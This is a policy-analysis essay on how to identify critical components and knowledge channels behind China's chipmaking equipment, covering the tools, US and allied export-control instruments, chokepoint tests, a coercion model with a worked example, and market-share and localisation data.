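# Finding the Critical Components and Knowledge Channels Behind China's Chipmaking Equipment, and Setting Export Control Priorities

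## Chipmaking tools, their components and the proposal to study both

Chipmaking tools, formally called semiconductor manufacturing equipment, are machines such as lithography scanners and plasma etchers that produce computer chips. A few companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make nearly all the advanced tools, and chip factories in China depend on them. The Chinese government has spent heavily to build up domestic toolmakers, which design and assemble these machines. Those companies still buy many of their components abroad and rely on know-how that foreign engineers developed over decades.

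In March 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, by Will Hunt, Saif Khan and Dahlia Peterson. The report described this dependence and what the US government might do about it. Most of its recommendations were for action, but one was that officials study which components China cannot replace and how foreign know-how reaches Chinese toolmakers. The MATCH Act, a 2026 bill in Congress, would make part of that study a legal requirement.

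### What the tools do

A chip factory, or fab, moves a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, back and forth among dozens of kinds of machines. Each machine adds, removes or alters a little material. The process can take more than a thousand steps, according to an OECD figure cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

Much of chipmaking consists of one sequence of steps, which the fab repeats for each layer of the chip. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (CSET, 2021), a survey by Khan, Alexander Mann and Peterson, describes the machines involved. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film that will become part of the transistors or the wiring between them. The finest method, atomic layer deposition, can lay down a film one atom thick. Another machine, the track, spins a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist across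 the film. A lithography scanner then projects the circuit pattern from a plate called a photomask onto the resist. The track dissolves the resist that the light has struck, and an etch tool makes the pattern permanent by cutting into the film where the resist has been removed.

Other machines support that loop. Cleaning tools strip off leftover resist. Ion implanters embed dopants, atoms that change how well different parts of the silicon conduct. The transistors would not switch without these dopants. Polishing tools flatten the wafer dozens of times during production. Inspection tools look for defects, and metrology tools measure the features the other machines have made. Without good inspection and metrology tools, a fab might put a ruined wafer through hundreds more steps before discovering the fault.

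Five companies hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking tools, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Chris McGuire worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, and wants the controls tightened. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, are strongest in deposition and etch. KLA, also American, specialises in inspection and metrology. Tokyo Electron of Japan sells tracks as well as deposition and etch tools, and ASML of the Netherlands dominates lithography. Applied Materials also makes ion implanters, as does Axcelis, a smaller American company.

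The Chinese toolmakers NAURA, AMEC and Piotech have won customers in etch or deposition. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which works on lithography, has had much less success. A July 2025 CSET analysis of sales data put Chinese companies' share of the world deposition market at 7 per cent in 2024, up from 2 per cent five years earlier, while their share of the lithography market had hardly changed.

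Lithography largely determines how small a fab can make a chip's features, because light of a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners send 193-nanometre light through a film of water, and only ASML and Nikon of Japan make them. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometre light, and only ASML makes them. The industry labels its generations of chips "nodes", such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The numbers no longer measure any particular feature of the chip, but each new node packs in roughly twice as many transistors as the one before. According to CSET's survey, immersion scanners can take mass production as far as the 7 nm node, and 5 nm requires EUV. McGuire says China might reach 5 nm without EUV, but probably with few usable chips on each wafer.

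This matters for artificial intelligence because training and running a large AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, and a denser chip does more of them for the same money and power. Khan (2021) estimated in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that, for a country held to older nodes, chips from just outside a 16 nm cut-off would be five times as costly as 5 nm chips, then the state of the art, and chips from just outside a 28 nm cut-off would be thirteen times as costly. The leading nodes have advanced since then, so the added cost of being held to older ones has grown.

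Tools also account for 70 to 80 per cent of the $10 billion to $20 billion cost of a new fab, and a single EUV scanner can cost nearly $400 million, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The primer puts China's production of AI chips in 2026 at 1 to 2 per cent of the American companies' total and attributes the gap to restrictions on tools. Other restrictions probably contribute. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* records that the United States also limits China's access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

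### Machines built from other companies' parts

A toolmaker designs the whole machine, often buys complex parts from specialist suppliers, and assembles and tunes the result. An EUV scanner has about 100,000 parts. Inside it, a laser strikes droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that emits extreme ultraviolet light, and a series of almost perfectly smooth mirrors carries the light to the wafer. The light source, laser amplifiers and mirrors each come from a specialised industry. Less exotic tools also combine specialised components. An etcher needs vacuum pumps to empty its chamber, a gas-delivery unit to feed it, and a radio-frequency generator to turn the gas into plasma.

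Chinese toolmakers work this way too. For its planned 28 nm immersion scanner, SMEE leads the design and integration while five or more other companies supply the key components, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm.

So a Chinese fab can get around a ban on finished tools. If it cannot buy an American etcher, it can buy a Chinese one, which may run on an imported pump and generator. US officials saw this gap, and their October 2022 rules covered components for chipmaking tools as well as the tools themselves, as *United States Announces Export Controls* explains. The US later blacklisted most of China's toolmakers, which cut them off from American parts. But when McGuire testified in November 2025, America's allies had no equivalent blacklist. They restricted a component only if it was specially designed for a tool they already controlled for all of China, so they would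 normally allow the export of a general-purpose vacuum pump.

Toolmakers often design their machines to take competing components from several vendors, and Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of such subsystems. A Chinese toolmaker that loses its American supplier can therefore often turn to a Japanese one. Replacing a restricted supplier with an unrestricted one in this way is called backfilling. McGuire regards it as a serious loophole, and the testimony supports that view. Because the components are interchangeable, toolmakers could also switch to a Chinese one once it is good enough, and closing the loophole would not prevent that.

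### The legal instruments

Most US restrictions on this trade require sellers to get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and much depends on how officials treat the applications. Khan observed in 2021 that officials usually approved applications they reviewed case by case, and argued that the rules would have little effect without a presumption of denial. For example, the bureau blacklisted SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in 2020 but kept granting licences to sell it tools, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*.

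The basic instrument of export control is the control list, a catalogue of goods, software and technology that need a licence for some or all destinations. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among about forty states, has a list that includes EUV scanners, and its members write the entries into their own law. New entries need the consent of every member, including Russia, so they are hard to add. National lists can also shrink as older technology drops off them. American sales of chipmaking tools to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019, which CSET attributed largely to the US list covering fewer tools.

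A government then has to decide whom the restriction covers. A country-wide control requires a licence for every buyer in a country. For example, no fab in China can get an EUV scanner without one, whoever owns the fab. An entity-based control applies only to named companies or sites. The best-known example is the US Entity List, which includes SMIC and most Chinese toolmakers. Some of ASML's DUV machines are under entity-based controls, so ASML may sell a scanner to one Chinese company but not to another. Country-wide controls are simpler to enforce, since a machine that never enters China cannot move from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one, but the seller loses more customers. A third kind of control is based on end use, and requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that an otherwise unrestricted machine will be used to make advanced chips.

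US law also covers some goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad falls under US controls if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment. A deposition tool from a factory in Singapore can need a US licence because it contains a chip made with American machines. McGuire considers the rule almost impossible to design around, since nearly every tool contains chips and nobody makes advanced chips without US technology. The rule's limits are political. IAPS gives the example of a Japanese toolmaker that needs a US licence to sell to China, but the version that Washington applied to chipmaking tools in December 2024 exempted goods from thirty-three allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

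A related rule, the de minimis threshold, sets the share of a foreign-made product's value that controlled US parts can make up before US rules apply to the whole product. For most goods bound for China the threshold is 25 per cent, so a $10 million machine is covered if it contains more than $2.5 million of controlled American parts. For certain tools the threshold is now zero, and a single such part is enough. As a side effect, foreign toolmakers that want to escape US rules have a reason to stop buying American components.

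The remaining instruments deal with knowledge and ownership. Controls on technical data cover information such as drawings, software and process recipes. An American supplier would need a licence to email the design of a controlled light source to Shanghai. These controls can also stop repairs, since service engineers often have to share such data to do the work. A deemed export is the same transfer made inside the United States. A company that shows the controlled design to a Chinese engineer in its California office needs a licence, unless the engineer holds a green card or US citizenship. Investment screening lets a government examine, and if necessary block, a foreign purchase of a domestic company. Such screening is meant for deals like the 2016 takeover of Mattson Technology, an American toolmaker, by the Chinese state-backed investor Beijing E-Town.

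### The five accelerants

Hunt, Khan and Peterson started from the view that China would find it very hard, but not impossible, to catch up in chipmaking tools. How fast China caught up would depend on its access to five things, which they called accelerants.

The first factor was specialised components, which they argued a company needs to build advanced tools, just as a fab needs tools to make chips. The second was government subsidies, which they expected to total billions of dollars over the following five years, probably more than such a young industry could use well. If so, a lack of money was not holding Chinese toolmakers back, and an American policy aimed only at subsidies would miss the harder constraints.

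Two of the accelerants were explicit knowledge and tacit know-how. Explicit knowledge is anything a person can write down or read off an object, and the report named inspection, reverse engineering and theft as the ways to get it. The report gave this as a second reason to restrict finished tools, especially those China had yet to acquire, because engineers cannot take apart a machine they do not have. Tacit know-how is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down, so it moves with the people who have it. The report counted roughly 1,100 Chinese nationals working at toolmakers outside China. Few returned to China, but those who did often got top jobs.

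The fifth accelerant was collaboration between toolmakers and fabs. A new tool needs years of trial in a working fab before it runs fast enough and spoils few enough wafers, and in 2021 Chinese toolmakers struggled to find fabs willing to run these trials. By July 2025, CSET was reporting that export controls had given Chinese fabs a stronger reason to buy domestic tools and help develop them. The 2021 report had recommended restricting foreign tools to weaken one accelerant, but the restrictions also strengthened another, so the five have to be treated as connected.

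### Why study the components first

The report called on the government to work with allies to immediately control the lithography components its authors already considered decisive. These were light sources, laser amplifiers and optics for EUV scanners, and light sources for immersion scanners. They had less information about components for other kinds of tools, so they asked the government to prioritize assessing component chokepoints, the value those components add to the finished tool, and the "vectors" of technology transfer. They wrote that the findings would reveal further policy options, including more components to control.

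A chokepoint is, roughly, an input that a country needs, cannot make well enough in the necessary volume, and can buy only from a few suppliers able to refuse it. A list of chokepoints needs to be paired with the question of added value, because a part can be very hard to obtain and still matter little if a toolmaker can leave it out and lose only a little speed or precision. "Vectors" are knowledge channels, the routes by which know-how reaches Chinese toolmakers, such as hiring, reverse engineering or the purchase of a foreign company.

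The CSET report's summary gives more options as the reason to extend controls only after such a study, but Khan's companion brief of January 2021 makes the fuller case. Khan argued that governments should control an item only if every country that produces it joins in and China cannot make it. Officials can check both conditions quickly for an EUV scanner. For a valve or a power supply, they would first have to identify every company in the world that makes a comparable one and find out whether a Chinese version already works in a fab.

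Getting this wrong can lose American companies business. Khan warned that even a licence requirement that officials nearly always waive can send customers to foreign suppliers, because they fear delay or a later refusal. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* goes further, arguing that broad American controls have sped up a Chinese drive to replace US toolmakers altogether. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also from the Washington think tank, disputes that the controls caused this. It points out that NAURA received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the main controls, and that China made its greatest progress in sectors with no controls at all. But those sectors may have been easier, in which case their progress is weak evidence about the effect of controls. The dispute is hard to settle with figures for whole industries. Data on individual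 components would make it easier, because an analyst could compare parts of similar difficulty that did and did not face controls.

Khan also gave a reason to control more tools. If the allies controlled lithography alone, China could spend billions of dollars a year on lithography and keep importing everything else. Replacing every critical tool at once would be much more daunting, and Khan thought China might decide to keep importing chips instead. The same reasoning applies to components, but only if the added components are real chokepoints. Controlling other components costs American and allied suppliers sales and does little to hinder China.

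A badly aimed rule can do more direct harm when it applies to knowledge channels. The 2021 report recommended tighter control of technical data but looser rules on deemed exports, with more exemptions and faster licences. The looser rules were meant to keep foreign engineers in the United States, working for American companies. A Chinese engineer who spends months waiting for permission to see a colleague's drawings may well take a job in Shanghai instead and take the know-how along.

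## What makes a component a chokepoint

In a 2026 letter that Reuters reported, the chairmen of two House committees asked for controls on chokepoint tools and components, meaning everything that "China cannot produce indigenously". That single test is too broad, because China may be unable to make a certain pump but still be able to buy it from six countries, at least one of which will always sell.

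### The tests

A component is a chokepoint only if the tool needs it. An analyst can check this by asking what the machine would do without it. An etcher can't make plasma without a radio-frequency generator, but with a cruder temperature sensor it might just process fewer wafers an hour. A component also matters more if it has many uses. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* singles out rapid thermal processing tools, which heat wafers briefly, because several steps of chipmaking depend on them. By the same reasoning, a generator used in both etchers and deposition tools matters more than a part found in one model.

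A component is a chokepoint only if its substitutes are too poor for the toolmaker to sell the machine with them. A substitute can be worse than the original and still be good enough. Purchase records are weak evidence that good substitutes are lacking, since a toolmaker may have stayed with one supplier for twenty years out of habit. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) warns that measures built on current trade can reflect habit and preference rather than real constraint.

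A chokepoint component must also have few suppliers. Khan attributed the small number of leading-edge chip companies to rising costs, economies of scale and the clustering of know-how, and the same forces probably apply to the components that are hardest to make. But counting only a toolmaker's direct suppliers can miss the chokepoint. VerWey (2022), in testimony to a US congressional commission, described supply chains as tiers, with an aircraft maker at the top and its engine and wing suppliers one tier below. If three companies sell generators but all buy the same transistor from one factory, the transistor is the chokepoint. Finding such a chokepoint takes detailed data and technical expertise, and VerWey noted that little data exists on lower-tier vendors in adversary countries.

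Those suppliers must be in states that are willing and legally able to act together. A company's nationality does not determine which state can control its exports. According to CSET, Applied Materials says it does half of its manufacturing in Singapore, and ordinary American controls typically do not stop shipments from a plant there. The foreign direct product rule can stop them, though CSET expected it to encourage companies to stop using American technology over the long run. McGuire doubts that they could (see the previous section).

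A component is a chokepoint only if China would be slow to develop its own version. McGuire cites an estimate by ASML's chief executive that China will need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines. That estimate is for a whole scanner, and individual parts may take anywhere from two to 15 years, so it is poor evidence about any one of them.

A chokepoint component has to be hard to stockpile, for example because it decays in storage or changes with every new model of the tool. A toolmaker with a large stock of durable valves can keep going for years without new supplies.

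Finally, governments must be able to enforce the ban. An EUV scanner is the size of a bus and hard to smuggle, while a power supply with thousands of ordinary industrial buyers is much easier to divert. *Great Power Chokepoints* (Duchâtel, 2022), a note for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, concluded that chokepoints will hold if governments enforce the controls strictly. Duchâtel considers intangible transfers, through research cooperation and recruitment, the hardest to stop. A ban on a generator delays Chinese companies less if they can hire its designers.

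A component's price does not determine whether it is a chokepoint. A tool's steel frame may cost far more than the seals in its chamber, but many workshops can build a frame. A high market share is not enough either. A company can hold 80 per cent of a market because it is slightly cheaper than its rivals, all of which would readily expand if it stopped selling. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) treats an input as a chokepoint if one country controls a dominant share of what the target buys and the target would struggle to find alternatives. The paper adds that most industries are not strategic by that standard.

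### The theory of economic coercion

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) asked how ordinary commerce gives some states power over others. They observed that global networks tend to run through a few central hubs because businesses find this efficient. Their main case was SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions among some 11,000 financial institutions. A state with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

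To have authority over a hub, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders, as well as having the hub on its territory. The United States, for example, could make internet companies hand over information but had no legal means of making them cut other countries off. Where several states share control of the hubs, they may have to coordinate. Farrell and Newman also said their theory does not fit the oil market, which has so many sellers that no single point controls the trade. The market for common vacuum pumps may be more like oil than like SWIFT.

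The panopticon effect has a counterpart in component sales. A company that sells generators to Chinese toolmakers learns how many they buy, and perhaps for which machines. After a ban, the company no longer learns this, and anyone assessing chokepoints loses a source of information.

In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, power becomes a quantity: the loss a target suffers when a dominant country withdraws the inputs it controls. Part of their calculation gives the rise in the effective cost of a group of competing imports:

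$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\omega}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here ω is the share of spending on those imports that goes to the suppliers making the threat. The other term, σ, measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. A high value means that the suppliers' products are nearly interchangeable, and a value close to 1 means that they are very poor substitutes. The economists used 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services. With those two values, the formula gives these results:

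| Share withdrawn | Cost multiplies by, with good substitutes (σ = 6) | Cost multiplies by, with poor substitutes (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 11 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 19 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 47 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 366 |

When substitutes are poor, the cost rises 47-fold at 95 per cent control but only 11-fold at 85 per cent, because the supply left to the buyer triples from 5 to 15 per cent. In this model, power over a buyer with no home production is proportional to the logarithm of the cost multiple. That power therefore halves when a rival source grows from 1 to 10 per cent of the market, whatever the value of σ. Growth from 10 to 20 per cent removes only about another 15 per cent of the original power.

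Clayton and colleagues give Russia as an example. After 2014 it developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which they think helps explain why the sanctions imposed from 2022 had a muted effect.

In the formula, the cost of losing any supplier grows without limit as σ approaches 1, even if the supplier's share is small, because production cannot continue without it.

For components, the shape of this curve is more useful than the exact figures. The economists estimated power over whole sectors of national economies, and they acknowledge that broad categories can hide particular inputs. They also assumed that the target had time to rearrange its purchases and was too small to affect world prices. Neither assumption suits a sudden ban on a component for which China is a large customer. A company with a tenth of the market cannot quadruple its output in a month, so at first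 it will protect China less than the formula implies. With a few years to expand, it could protect China much more.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that the world uses 1,000 radio-frequency generators of one type each year. An American company makes 550 of them, a Japanese company makes 350 and a Chinese company makes 100. Chinese toolmakers use 400, including all 100 from the Chinese company.

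The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentage shares:

$$55^2 + 35^2 + 10^2 = 3{,}025 + 1{,}225 + 100 = 4{,}350$$

A monopoly would score 10,000. Albert Hirschman proposed the index in 1945 in a study of how countries gain power through trade, though economists now apply it mostly to companies. In this example, it shows that the market is concentrated but not who could deny supplies to whom. If the Japanese and Chinese companies swapped market shares, the index would still be 4,350, but China would make 350 of the 400 generators it uses.

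Now suppose that the United States alone bans sales to China. Chinese toolmakers need 300 imported generators, and the Japanese company makes 350. If it sends 300 to China, it can't supply all its customers elsewhere, but the American company has generators to spare and can supply the rest. Buyers outside China need 600 and can get 550 from the American company and 50 from the Japanese one. The ban changes who buys from whom, but every buyer still gets the generators it needs.

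Real markets adjust less smoothly, because toolmakers have to test a new generator and retune the machine around it. The American company also might not win over its rival's old customers. Still, something similar has happened with finished tools. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that non-US toolmakers were selling billions of dollars' worth of tools a year to Chinese buyers that American companies could not freely supply.

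If Japan joins the ban, Chinese toolmakers can get only 100 of the 400 generators they need each year. The index reflects this difference if the two allies are treated as a single supplier, because their combined 90 per cent share raises it to 8,200. The allies also lose more sales under this ban, 300 of their two companies' combined 900 a year.

When the shortage begins depends on how many generators the Chinese toolmakers have stored. Say they have 600. Each year they use 400 and receive 100 from the domestic company, so they take 300 out of storage:

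$$\frac{600}{400-100} = 2 \text{ years}$$

That calculation assumes that domestic output stays at 100. Suppose the Chinese company instead raises its annual output by 100 every year. The toolmakers then take 300 generators from storage in the first year, 200 in the second and 100 in the third, for a total of exactly 600. In the fourth year the company makes all 400, so the ban never causes a shortage. A stockpile is useful mainly for covering the gap until domestic production catches up, so an analyst can't judge how much its size matters without knowing how fast that production is growing.

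Advance warning of a ban gives toolmakers time to stockpile generators, so they can last longer once it starts. If domestic output stays flat, every 300 extra generators they buy beforehand give them another year. Baumgartner (2026) recognised this danger in the terms for extending the deadline in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version of the MATCH Act.

A toolmaker needs every component to complete a machine, so the scarcest one limits output. Suppose an etcher takes one generator, one gas-delivery unit and one vacuum pump, and a toolmaker can get 100 generators, 250 gas units and 400 pumps this year. It can build 100 etchers. A ban that cut its pump supply to 200 would not reduce that number, and pump makers would lose 200 sales. But if the toolmaker could later get 400 generators, gas units would limit it to 250 etchers, and a pump ban would lower that limit to 200. Officials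 therefore need to know which component is scarcest now and which would be scarcest next.

The same limit applies to stockpiles. If all components are banned, a toolmaker with five years' worth of generators and one year's worth of pumps can build etchers for only one year. Its main option after that is to redesign the machine to work without the missing part, which is one reason an engineer needs to judge whether a component's substitutes are poor.

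### What US law tells officials to consider

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires an ongoing interagency search for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials must consider the development of these technologies in foreign countries, how controls may affect their development in the United States, and how well controls would limit their spread abroad.

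Foreign development overlaps with much of the tests on suppliers, substitutes and indigenisation. It differs slightly from foreign availability, because a Chinese company may be developing a generator that nobody can buy yet. According to the act's general statement of policy, elsewhere in the U.S. Code, controls that only one country imposes on items widely available abroad are generally less effective, and officials should limit their use. The American-only ban on generators is one such control.

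A control's effectiveness depends on joint action, stockpiles and enforcement. The statement of policy states that multilateral controls are the most effective and that enforcement requires strong monitoring, intelligence and investigation.

None of the chokepoint tests covers the effect on American development. A generator could pass all of them and still be a bad thing to control if its American maker funded research with Chinese sales. The three statutory factors also leave out how much a tool depends on the component, so officials would have to consider that when they decide whether the technology is essential to national security. The act sets no weights or thresholds, so two agencies could examine the same generator and reasonably disagree.

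The required procedure can weaken a control. The search must include a period of public notice and comment, which alerts buyers and lets them stock up. The Commerce Department can avoid this with an interim control, for instance by telling a company directly that it needs a licence. The State Department must also propose each technology to the relevant multilateral regimes. If a regime has not listed the technology within three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the American control. In the example with rising output, the Chinese company needs only those three years to become able to meet all domestic demand.

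It is also unclear how far this process applies to components. The Semiconductor Industry Association, or SIA (2020), which represents American chip companies, argued that it should cover only "technologies", not "commodities" or "software". In export control law, technology means information, such as the drawings of a generator, and the generator itself is a commodity. On the association's reading, officials could use this process for the drawings but would have to control the generator under the act's general powers over exported items. Those powers are broad, so the dispute is mainly about which procedure the government must follow to restrict a component.

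### How a ban can undermine itself

The calculations above took the Chinese supplier's growth as given, but a ban is likely to speed it up. A toolmaker that can buy an American generator has little reason to risk its machines on a worse domestic one. If it can buy only the domestic one, the domestic company gets more orders, can charge more, and hears from its customers about every failure. In the worked example, an American-only ban sends most of this business to the Japanese company, while a joint ban leaves all of it to the Chinese one. The joint ban therefore causes a worse shortage but also gives the Chinese company a larger reward for ending it.

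Farrell and Newman expected targets to react in this way. They wrote that the Chinese government appeared to rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers when the United States moved to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers. In the model built by Clayton and colleagues, governments that expect pressure support domestic alternatives, even inferior ones. A dominant country can therefore preserve its power by committing to use less of it. CSIS also argues that American controls sped up China's drive to replace US toolmakers. It adds that third-country companies pick up some of the lost sales, and that American companies have less to spend on research.

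Supporters of controls reply that China had already decided to replace its foreign suppliers. A Commerce Department rule in the Federal Register (2024) describes a decades-long effort to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry. If that is right, holding off on controls would have preserved American sales for a while but not China's dependence, and Chinese toolmakers would have benefited from the components they bought in the meantime.

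This is a strong answer to the claim that controls gave China the idea, but a much weaker one to the claim that they sped things up. A government can want domestic generators for thirty years while its toolmakers keep buying American ones, because it is the toolmakers who lose customers when a part fails. A ban stops them from choosing the American part. The real disagreement is over how long a shortage the ban causes and how much sooner the Chinese supplier catches up because of it.

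The case for restraint also depends on what a government wants from a chokepoint. Clayton and colleagues model a country that threatens to cut off supplies in order to win concessions, and such a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. A government that wants to keep China from making advanced chips gains nothing while it lets sales of a generator continue, but it still has reason to be selective about what it bans. If a Chinese company could replace the generator within a year, a ban would cause at most a year of shortage and would help that company get started. If replacement would take ten years, the ban would create the same incentive to develop a substitute, but Chinese toolmakers would have to manage without one for most of a decade.

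## Market-share and trade data

An analyst can start on several of the chokepoint tests using only sales records. If companies in two or three allied countries make nearly all the world's sales of a machine, and Chinese companies make almost none, that machine is at least a candidate chokepoint. Counting sales takes little effort and can cover dozens of products at once, but it works much better for finished tools than for the components inside them.

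### From sales to a list of chokepoints

Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, divided the industry into segments and then into individual products, such as high-current ion implanters. For each kind of tool, they looked up the market size, the leading companies and China's share, mostly for 2019. They assigned each company's sales to its headquarters country and found that American companies made 44 per cent of fab tool sales, Japanese companies 29 per cent, European companies 23 per cent and Chinese companies 1 per cent.

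Khan and colleagues called a product a chokepoint if advanced chips required it, only the United States and its allies made it, and they rated China's capabilities in it as low or worse. They based the ratings on their own judgement and did not treat a low Chinese market share as proof of weakness, so the ratings sometimes went against the sales figures. American companies made all the world's laser systems for marking wafers, but these machines are simple enough that China could readily build them. Chinese companies had only 0.7 per cent of the market for plasma deposition tools, but they rated China's capabilities there as moderate, noting that Piotech purportedly had a tool fit for the 5 nm node.

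Khan turned this work into an appendix of chokepoints, from photoresists to chip designs. Each entry gives the smallest group of countries that would have to join a control, and whether China's access was already restricted. A control on EUV scanners requires only the Netherlands, one on immersion scanners requires the Netherlands and Japan, and one on advanced ion implanters requires the United States, Japan and Taiwan. This list of governments to approach is probably the most useful thing an official can get from market-share data.

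The appendix has no entries for tool components. Khan discusses the inputs to EUV scanners, such as mirrors and laser amplifiers, only in the main text. Some entries also soon became outdated. The appendix includes polishing tools, although the companion survey had rated China's capabilities in them as moderate. China's share of world sales of these tools was still 1.5 per cent in 2022, according to CSET, and almost 11 per cent a year later.

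According to Khan, a chokepoint is more robust if the item is a physical thing that is hard to steal or copy, is expensive, takes tacit know-how to make, and has few suppliers for natural economic reasons such as high capital costs. CSET describes polishing tools as less complex than other fab tools, so it is not very surprising that the chokepoint on them gave way early. Sales records can show how many suppliers there are, but they help little in judging how hard a product is to copy.

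The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, an online map of the chip industry built on CSET's data, automatically flags concentrated markets. The darkest shade means that companies from one country have more than 75 per cent of a product's market, and a medium shade means that companies from three or fewer countries have 75 per cent. The July 2025 version uses 2024 figures for most products and figures from 2019 or 2022 for the rest.

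The 75 per cent line is a convenience that treats shares of 76 and 100 per cent alike, though in the model of economic coercion described in the previous section, much of a supplier's power depends on the last few percentage points of market share. The shading also does not reflect how hard the equipment is to make. Japanese companies account for 88 per cent of wafer handler sales, but the Emerging Technology Observatory describes these machines as fairly simple and lists five other countries, including China, that produce them.

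Readers can also only partly check the underlying figures. Researchers compiled the original dataset by hand from the 2021 survey, and a second person reviewed the information for about three quarters of the companies, according to the documentation for the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset*. Some figures came from commercial research firms that do not fully disclose their methods.

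The Explorer now assigns each company to the country of its ultimate parent, wherever its factories are. This matters for Mattson Technology, an American toolmaker with a Chinese owner. The 2021 survey listed Mattson as American and found no Chinese maker of rapid thermal processing tools. An Observatory article based on the older data also counted Mattson towards a 90 per cent American share of that market. CSET's 2025 analysis counted Mattson as Chinese. Mattson is the world's leading seller of dry strippers, which remove leftover photoresist, and probably accounts for most of the 35 per cent of that market that CSET credits to China. Export control officials need to know both where Mattson operates and who owns it.

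### What changed between 2019 and 2024

*Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive*, which CSET published in July 2025, repeated the count with 2024 sales. The data come from TechInsights, a market research firm that combines toolmakers' self-reported revenue with public information and modelling. TechInsights' *Semiconductor Market Research Methodology* says the firm tries to estimate each figure in at least three ways, and that its method "relies heavily on market simulation". The shares are therefore estimates, and a difference of a percentage point or two between companies may not mean much.

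China's market share often varies more within a kind of tool than between kinds. In deposition, China had 7 per cent of world sales in 2024. NAURA alone had raised China's share of physical vapour deposition, a method used mostly for metal films, from 1 to 10 per cent. In atomic layer deposition, which leading-edge chips need, China had less than 1 per cent and had gained nothing since 2019. In testing equipment for simple chips, it had 69 per cent. On the whole, Chinese companies did best where the machines were easiest to build. Dry etching is an exception, because it matters more for advanced chips than wet etching does, yet China's share of dry etch sales rose by 9 percentage points to 11 per cent while every other country's share fell.

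China gained almost no market share in lithography. Dutch companies had 79 per cent of sales and Japanese companies 17 per cent. SMEE had 4 per cent of the market for i-line tools, which print the coarse patterns of older chips. Even that share may overstate its position in chipmaking, because the 2021 survey found that SMEE's i-line machines went largely to chip packaging rather than chip fabrication. CSET concludes that lithography "remains the critical chokepoint". The sales data support this for finished scanners, because Chinese fabs badly want domestic scanners but still buy very few.

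CSET warns that market share is a lagging measure and advises against using it to judge what a particular company can build. A tool on trial in a fab has no sales yet. For example, the House Select Committee on the CCP cites a report that SMIC was testing a prototype DUV scanner from the Chinese company Yuliangsheng. That scanner would add nothing to China's share of the lithography market. TechInsights also leaves out tools that a conglomerate makes only for its own use. This gap could matter in China, where Huawei, according to the committee, directs a network of fabs and toolmakers.

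High sales can overstate a company's technical ability, because it can sell many etchers for older chips without being able to make one for the newest. The Japanese research firm Global Net ranked NAURA as the world's fifth-largest toolmaker in 2025, up from eighth in 2022, and placed three Chinese companies in the top 20. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) reported this as a milestone. NAURA's growth is real, but the ranking measures only size. The newspaper puts only ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron ahead of NAURA, even though KLA's yearly revenue is roughly twice NAURA's, so the ranking presumably leaves out inspection tools.

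### Localisation rates and why they disagree

A localisation rate is the share of China's tool purchases that Chinese companies supply. It shows China's dependence on foreign tools more directly than Chinese toolmakers' share of world sales does, because those toolmakers sell mostly at home. *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026*, by the French market research firm Yole Group, gives rates for 2025 by type of tool.

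| Kind of tool | China's share of world sales, 2019 to 2024 (CSET) | Chinese companies' share of China's market, 2025 (Yole Group) |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 2% to 7% | over 30% |
| Etch and clean | under 3% to almost 9% | over 30% |
| Polishing | up 8 points | over 30% |
| Ion implantation, resist processing, inspection and metrology | – | about 12% |
| Lithography | hardly any change | under 5% |

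Yole adds that the Chinese lithography companies concentrate on advanced packaging. The rate for scanners that print chips is therefore lower still.

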